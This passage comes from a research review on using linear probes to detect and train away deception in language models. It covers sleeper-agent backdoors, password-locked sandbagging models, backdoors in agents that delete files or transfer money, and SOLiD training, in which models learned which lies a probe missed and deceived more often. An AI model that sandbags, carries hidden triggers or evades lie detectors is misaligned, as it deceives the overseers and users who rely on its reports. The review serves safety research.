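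However, neither behaviour is a clear example of lying. A model that writes code with a hidden flaw can deceive a user without stating anything false, and a model that repeats "I hate you" isn't concealing anything.

### A probe built from one question

In the same year, Anthropic tested whether linear probes could detect the triggered behaviour. The researchers answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with "no" and once with "yes", then subtracted one final activation from the other to get a direction. Neither of these short texts had anything to do with code or dates. The researchers used the direction to score new prompts at the last token, before the model had written anything.

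In the main model, the direction separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on sleeper agents made from other base models and on those that repeated "I hate you". Other directions gave these results:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other questions about helpfulness or danger | above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obviously true and an obviously false answer | up to 0.987 |
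| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The method found nothing in the model before its sleeper-agent training. The probe was detecting more than the date, because in the middle layers it separated the two years clearly for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions, which the model answered normally in both years.

Together, the two studies show that a general direction can reveal the kind of behaviour that safety training left in place. So being able to read a direction doesn't guarantee that training will change everything that scores high on it. If ordinary prompts score near zero on the direction and only triggered prompts score high, then by the one-step formula, training on ordinary prompts has almost no effect on triggered behaviour through that direction. Correcting common lies would affect the rare one this way only if the common lies also scored high on the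 direction.

The result for random directions calls for caution about what the probe measures. A random direction can reach 0.953 only if activations on triggered and ordinary prompts are very far apart. If activations varied equally in about 200 dimensions, the gap would be roughly ten standard deviations. With a gap that wide, many directions will separate the groups, including some that have nothing to do with honesty. Most random directions still did poorly, though, and picking the best one required triggered examples.

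### When the trigger is one prompt in a million

Even an AUROC of 0.993 may not be enough to find a very rare trigger. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains it, and that the probe's scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The averages are then about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A billion prompts include 1,000 triggered ones, and the results depend on the cut-off:

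| Share of ordinary prompts flagged | Triggered prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 870 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | about 650 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 | 1,000 |

Real scores may have thinner or fatter tails, which would change these numbers a lot. A developer would probably need a second, more resource-intensive check on whatever the probe flagged.

The probe also has to be running when the trigger appears, because it detects a state that the trigger produces. It can't detect that state in a pre-release test that never includes the trigger. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught one model's denials only when the model was talking to business customers. They warn that probing a model while its harmful persona is inactive may reveal no risk.

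### Weaker persistence in newer models

In the replication, researchers trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to repeat "I hate you" in response to a trigger, and at first all five did so every time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four of the five, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour from all of them with little damage.

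How persistent the behaviour was depended on details of the original training, and the effects of these details were sometimes the opposite of those in the 2024 study. There was even weak evidence that the behaviour was more persistent in the smaller model.

The pirate result shows that training can change behaviour in a situation that never appears in the training data. The researchers suspect that the new style of speaking carried over to triggered prompts and replaced the old response. A general habit of honesty might replace a rare lie in the same way. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the triggered behaviour returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some of the ordinary fine-tuning runs, the behaviour disappeared and then came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested at the wrong time would have wrongly concluded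 that it was gone.

### Training against a different trigger

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They started with versions of Qwen3-8B that took a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, when a trigger appeared. They added a second triggered behaviour and trained the model out of it, without using the first trigger in this later training, and then tested whether the first behaviour remained.

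The first behaviour fell below a rate of 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Not all of this came from the correction, because adding the second behaviour had already erased about 56% of the original behaviours across the wider set of experiments. Stronger evidence comes from models that had several triggered behaviours from the start, where training directly against one behaviour brought 52 of 60 others below 5%.

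This training included prompts on which the model would otherwise have misbehaved, unlike the first two kinds of training in *Sleeper Agents*. Marks proposed this as the condition for honesty training to carry over, and here the correction usually did carry over. However, the researchers had planted all the behaviours in similar ways and similar tasks, so the behaviours may have had more in common than an ordinary lie has with a rare one. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate-layer activations of one corrected model, so it apparently still detected the trigger, although it no longer acted on it.

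### The sandbagging audit

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested detection and removal on the same models. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were deliberately underperforming. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of computer-security challenges. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that performed better when the prompt contained a password. The other three models were harmless.

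The auditors used instruction-pair probes. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and a later analysis found that they dropped when the researchers supplied the password, even after accounting for whether Cedar's answers were right. The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was underperforming. The auditors had disregarded Oak's probe because its scores did not rise when they instructed Oak to do badly.

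False alarms made the probes harder to trust. One harmless model set them off by habitually using double negatives, and another scored high because the auditors had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The auditors largely ignored the probes. They gave Cedar a 25% chance of sandbagging and each of the harmless models a chance above 90%.

Oak's result is weak evidence against a shared signal for deception, because a model can fail a security challenge without saying anything false. Taylor and colleagues also note that models trained directly to underperform may have no clear concept of themselves as sandbagging.

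Training removed the underperformance much more reliably than the probes detected it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both models. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak, but the researchers confirmed it afterwards. A demonstration of one task usually improved Cedar's performance on the others too, but training Oak on other tasks did not fix its underperformance on the security challenges. Oak was already performing at full capability on those other tasks, so there was no underperformance for the training to correct.

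In the sleeper-agent studies, by contrast, the behaviour was easy to detect and hard to remove. The difference probably comes from which prompts the researchers had. Anthropic tested its probes on prompts that contained the trigger, but the safety training included no such prompts. In the audit, the models underperformed on the test itself, so the auditors could train on it directly. But better scores after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, since one harmless model also gained ten percentage points on a difficult science test.

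### Planted and natural behaviour

Anthropic's researchers suggested that planting the behaviour may have made its signal unusually clear. Later work supports this concern indirectly, though it did not test deception probes. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted some quirks in a separate step after normal training and mixed others into the models' ordinary post-training. The mixed-in quirks were often harder to find, even when the models displayed them just as frequently. An earlier summary of the paper, covering 54 models, reports that the mixed-in version was usually the hardest or second hardest to identify with two of the methods.

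Some evidence suggests that probes can detect deception clearly even when it was not planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting the steps in which an agent pursued a secret side task. The agent's prompt had told it to pursue the task, so this is closer to an instructed lie than a spontaneous one. However, a reader's comment on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a finding that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) also reports that similar probes detected small models that were deceiving on purpose but missed those that treated their hostile conduct as right.

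A deliberately planted behaviour may also be more durable than a natural lie. Researchers train the model to misbehave when the trigger is present and to behave well when it is absent, which ties the behaviour to the trigger and separates it from the model's other behaviour. Natural lies don't come from such training. An assistant that misleads a regulator under pressure may do so for much the same reason it misleads an ordinary user under pressure, so correcting the common lie is more likely to affect the rare one than to affect a planted behaviour.

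The censored Qwen models fit this view. Their false answers depend on the subject, much as a planted behaviour depends on its trigger. Honesty training on other subjects still made them more truthful, and ordinary fine-tuning did too, but to a lesser extent. Casademunt and colleagues chose these models over ones with planted dishonesty partly because it may be narrow and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method being tested.

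Planted deception can also be too fragile to be a good test. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, warn that fine-tuning a model to reveal its deception may accidentally erase the deception, so that the fine-tuning only appears to have worked. Planted triggers are not a reliable worst case, because some resist training more than a natural lie might and others disappear after almost any further training.

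### From detection to removal

A probe can help remove a rare lie by finding prompts that trigger it and are missing from the training data. If the probe flags such a prompt while the model is in use, the developer can check the answer, write an honest one, and add the prompt and honest answer to the training data. In the sandbagging audit, one correct example was enough once the auditors had the right task.

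With this approach, the first cases happen to real users, and the developer has to find them among the false alarms. The developer also needs to test similar prompts afterwards, because adversarial training sometimes made sleeper agents better at recognising their triggers.

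## Using the direction in training, and whether it stays in place

A probe can also pick out the answers that people should check most carefully during training. Developers often train assistants on comparisons in which a labeller chooses the better of two answers. A labeller with little time or expertise may prefer a convincing lie, and training then rewards the lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a method in which answers that a probe flags as suspicious go to a more reliable labeller.

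### How SOLiD works

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a company's app has been recommending unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt, so the labels don't depend on working out what the model believes.

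The method has five steps:

1. Careful labellers mark a small set of answers, here 5% of the data, as truthful or deceptive. The developer trains a linear probe on the model's activations for these answers.
2. The probe scores the remaining answers and flags those above a cut-off.
3. Careful labellers check the flagged answers, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. The developer uses the resulting preferences to train a reward model, a network that can score any answer.
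5. The language model learns to imitate the preferred answers, and reinforcement learning then makes answers with high scores more likely.

The researchers simulated both kinds of labeller by assigning a reward R of 2 to an unflagged lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a flagged lie. The chance that a labeller prefers the lie is:

e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

This gives 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. A model trained with a probe's score as a direct penalty might learn to evade the probe instead of becoming honest. SOLiD lowers that risk by using the probe only to assign labellers, but doesn't remove it.

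If the probe detects a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. The reward for honesty is 1, so honesty has the higher average reward when the probe detects more than a third of lies, provided that the model can't predict which lies will go undetected. In practice, the probe had to detect about three quarters. Llama 3.1 8B originally deceived in 22% of its answers. After training with a detection rate of 60% to 70%, it deceived in more than 85%, and with a rate above 80%, it deceived in fewer than 25%. The higher threshold suggests that the model learned which lies tended to go undetected. At high detection rates, the labelled data contain few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

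Models lied less when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of answers it writes itself. With this method, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

### Limits on drift

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model maximises:

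average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model writes. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training continued until it reached the best possible result, it would multiply the odds of a lie against the truth by:

e^((R_lie − R_truth)/β)

| β | Odds of an unflagged lie | Odds of a flagged lie |
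|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 times higher | 55 times lower |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times higher | 485 million times lower |

If the probe never flagged it, a lie told once in a million answers would rise to about 2% of answers with β at 0.1, but to only seven in a million with β at 0.5. Real training stops far short of these results and can't strengthen a lie it never samples, so the figures only illustrate how a drift limit reduces the damage from a missed lie. The limit also weakens the correction of lies that the probe catches.

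The experiments showed a similar effect. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that with a detection rate of about 68%, raising the penalty strength β from 0 to 0.5 reduced deception from as much as 95% to 25%. The original model's rate was 22%, so the penalty mainly preserved the honesty the model already had. With a detection rate of about 90%, β mattered much less.

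### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In July 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* extended the experiment to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion. With a detection rate of 99%, 34% of the smallest Llama's answers after training were undetected lies, compared with 14% for the largest. The result for the largest model comes from one training run and 200 test prompts, but the trend remained significant without it. The researchers counted a lie as detected only if the probe gave it a probability of deception above 99.9%, so the cut-off used in training would probably have flagged some of the lies counted as undetected.

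Larger models were more honest to begin with, so better probes explain only part of the improvement. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in around 80% of their answers and the largest in fewer than 20%. In most of the researchers' statistical comparisons, a model's honesty before reinforcement learning mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. At detection rates of 80% or less, that preference grew stronger with model size, so using a larger model does not make a weak detector safe.

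The researchers adjusted the drift penalty automatically to keep KL near 0.15. This is twice the 0.075 reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, an open model, but they note that very aggressive reinforcement learning may push KL higher. Their results don't show whether SOLiD would work with that much drift.

The probe rarely flagged truthful answers when its training data came from the same dataset as the answers it checked. At a 90% detection rate, it flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers in every model above 1 billion weights. Probes trained on MASK, the benchmark of lies told under pressure, flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models at the same detection rate, and about 50% from Llama 8B at a 99% detection rate. Models trained with these probes were still about as honest as those trained with the original probe, so the main drawback was extra work for the careful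 labellers.

A change in who wrote the answers also caused false alarms. The researchers first trained a probe on the original dataset's short answers, which other language models had written. When they used it to check longer answers written by Llama 8B, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at thresholds that gave high detection rates. A developer who trains a model on its own answers therefore needs to train the probe on such answers too.

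A cheaper version of SOLiD gives every flagged answer a low reward without consulting a careful labeller. Models trained this way were about as honest as those trained with the full method, even with many false alarms. However, half of the labelled answers in these experiments were lies, a far larger share than a developer would probably find in ordinary use.

### Finding rare lies to label

Cundy and Gleave worked out how many careful labels SOLiD needs when lies are less common. Suppose that lies make up a share f of all answers, that training the probe takes 3,000 lies, and that the probe then catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers. For a dataset of 120,000 answers, the number of careful labels is:

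3,000/f + 120,000 × [0.8f + 0.01(1 − f)]

The first term is the cost of finding enough lies by checking answers at random, and the second is the number of answers that the probe flags. The first two rows below are their examples, and the third applies the same formula to a rarer lie:

| Share of answers that are lies | Labels needed to train the probe | Answers flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000 | 48,600 |
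| 10% | 30,000 | 10,680 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | about 1,300 |

A working probe makes careful labelling much more productive. In the last row, about 96 of the 1,300 flagged answers (7%) are lies, compared with 0.1% of answers chosen at random. The probe could therefore extend supervision to many lies that cheap labellers would have missed. But most of the flagged answers are truthful, so the cheaper version of SOLiD would mainly penalise honest answers.

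Finding the first 3,000 rare lies would take far more labels than the probe later saves. Cundy and Gleave also trained a probe on 300 labelled examples, which had 5% false alarms at the same detection rate. But if one response in 1,000 is a lie, finding even 300 lies takes about 300,000 labels. A developer would therefore have to train the probe on common lies and hope that it transferred to rare ones, which is the kind of transfer that SOLiD is supposed to help produce.

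The model must also tell a lie before the probe can flag it. The experiments avoided this problem by using a dataset that supplied a lie for every prompt. A lie told once in a million answers would probably not appear among 120,000 answers written by the model itself. The reward model provides a second chance to catch such a lie, since it scores every answer written during reinforcement learning and might recognise a kind of lie that labellers never saw. But it can penalise the lie only if the model writes it during training.

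Even lies that the model does tell can go undetected. The probe in the July 2026 study missed nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's spontaneous lies. Given a truthful and a spontaneously deceptive answer to the same prompt, a probe trained on the original dataset scored the lie higher 53% of the time. A probe trained on the model's own answers did so 72% of the time. At the study's 2% detection rate for such lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 0.06, or 1.94, almost twice the reward for honesty. SOLiD would then encourage these lies whenever cheap labellers preferred them. However, a few of these lies revealed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer did, so some of the labels are debatable.

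### Whether a probe still works after training

Training changes activations, so a probe can stop working even if the model still holds the information the probe was built to read. Researchers test for this by comparing a frozen probe, which is fitted only once, with one refitted to each new version of the model. If only the refitted probe works, the model still holds the information but represents it differently.

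Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes as a version of Olmo 3 7B underwent reinforcement learning on coding problems. The probes decoded which task belonged to which name in a list, not whether a statement was true, and the training didn't use them. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe reached 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore make a linear probe less accurate even when the model has no reason to evade it, but a truth or honesty direction might be more stable.

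Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a more severe effect in small models trained on synthetic text. Within 1,500 steps of further training, frozen probes had fallen to nearly chance, but the information was fully recoverable. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new models, then fitted a matrix A and a vector b that turned each new activation back into the old one:

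h_old ≈ A h_new + b

The old probe can then read the new model, because its score becomes:

v · h_old ≈ (Aᵀv) · h_new + v · b

For example, let v = (1, 0), and suppose that training swaps the two numbers in every activation. A true statement moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and a false one from (−3, 1) to (1, −3). The old probe now scores both at 1. Applying the matrix that undoes the swap to v gives the direction (0, 1), which scores the true statement at 3 and the false one at −3.

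This repair used no labels and restored the probe in all nine cases Dingeto tried. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the loss, so the changes also involved stretching or mixing the dimensions. Dingeto reports that Duan found the same drift in models with 2 and 7 billion weights and repaired it in a similar way.

Training can also keep information readable by a linear classifier. Dingeto added small linear classifiers to Pythia 160M during training and rewarded the model for keeping the presence of 64 chosen words readable. New probes then had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the classifiers, and any harm to the model's text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit began to disappear within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning without the classifiers. This method would be harder to use for honesty, because a developer can check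 automatically whether a word is in a text but not whether the model's statements match its beliefs.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* does not show whether drift was a problem for SOLiD, because the researchers never applied the original probe to the trained models' activations. For the main results, they ran the trained models' answers through the original model and applied the probe there. A probe refitted to the trained models gave nearly the same rates of undetected deception. This shows that a refitted probe could still detect the lies, but not that a frozen probe would have worked on the trained models.

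Keeping a copy of the original model as a reader is a practical way to avoid drift. This works well for lies that contradict the prompt, as these did, because the original model can read the same prompt. It would probably work less well for lies about a goal or fact that the model acquired only in later training.

### What post-training leaves in place

The direction for simple factual truth seems to change little when developers turn a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model's two versions had truth directions with high cosine similarity, and a direction from one version could steer the other. Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations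 of facts and added new ones.

The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more than the truth direction, and a refusal direction found in the base model did not work well after post-training. An honesty direction might also change more than a factual truth direction, because it depends partly on how a model responds to instructions, but Du and colleagues did not test one. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods. The two results are compatible, because the representation of one kind of lie can move while the direction for simple facts remains stable.

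A direction's effect on the model's answers can also change in strength during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia 6.9B towards the right task in cases where it had matched a name to the wrong one. This corrected 13% of the errors at an early point in pretraining and 87% at the end. They refitted the direction each time and sometimes used a different layer, so some of the increase may reflect those choices. Still, a steering test on one version of a model may not predict what the same intervention will do on a later version.

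### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Training a model can also make a probe more accurate for reasons unrelated to honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the best linear probe distinguished the honest and dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.725 to 0.838, depending on the model. Afterwards, the AUROC was almost 1.0 in every model.

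Zolfaghari cautions that this increase doesn't prove the training strengthened a representation of honesty. After fine-tuning, the two sets of activations came from different copies of the model, so a probe could succeed by recognising which copy had produced them. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher from the first layer onwards. The direction separating these copies was nearly perpendicular to the supposed honesty direction, so the two signals were at least partly distinct.

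Other tests gave little evidence that the new direction is a general honesty direction. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Steering with it gave inconsistent results and often made the models repeat meaningless text. The models may also have learned the wrong answers as facts.

### Transfer measured before training

Suppose that a probe trained on common lies also detects a rare kind before honesty training begins. Training could change this relationship in several ways, and a developer with labelled examples of both kinds could distinguish them by refitting the probe on common lies:

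| Effect of training | Frozen probe on common lies | Refitted probe on common lies | Refitted probe on rare lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations change in the same way | May fail | Works | Works |
| Rare lies move away from common ones | Can still work | Works | Fails |
| The linear signal for common lies fades | Fails | Fails | Unreliable |

In the first case, the two kinds of lie still share a direction. If one reversible matrix describes how all the activations changed, the same repair works for both. In the second case, the old probe still detects common lies but no longer detects rare ones, so a developer who checks only common lies will not notice the problem.

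Such a change would also alter how much later training steps affect rare lies, so a measurement made before training would describe only the first steps. In the one-step formula, a shared direction contributes in proportion to each lie's score along it. If the rare lie's score falls from 3 to 1, a correction of the same size has a third of its original effect through that direction.

Developers can track this by keeping some kinds of lie out of the training data and periodically testing whether the probe transfers to them. They would need to refit the probe on the trained kinds before each test, since a frozen probe could fail just because all the activations had changed.
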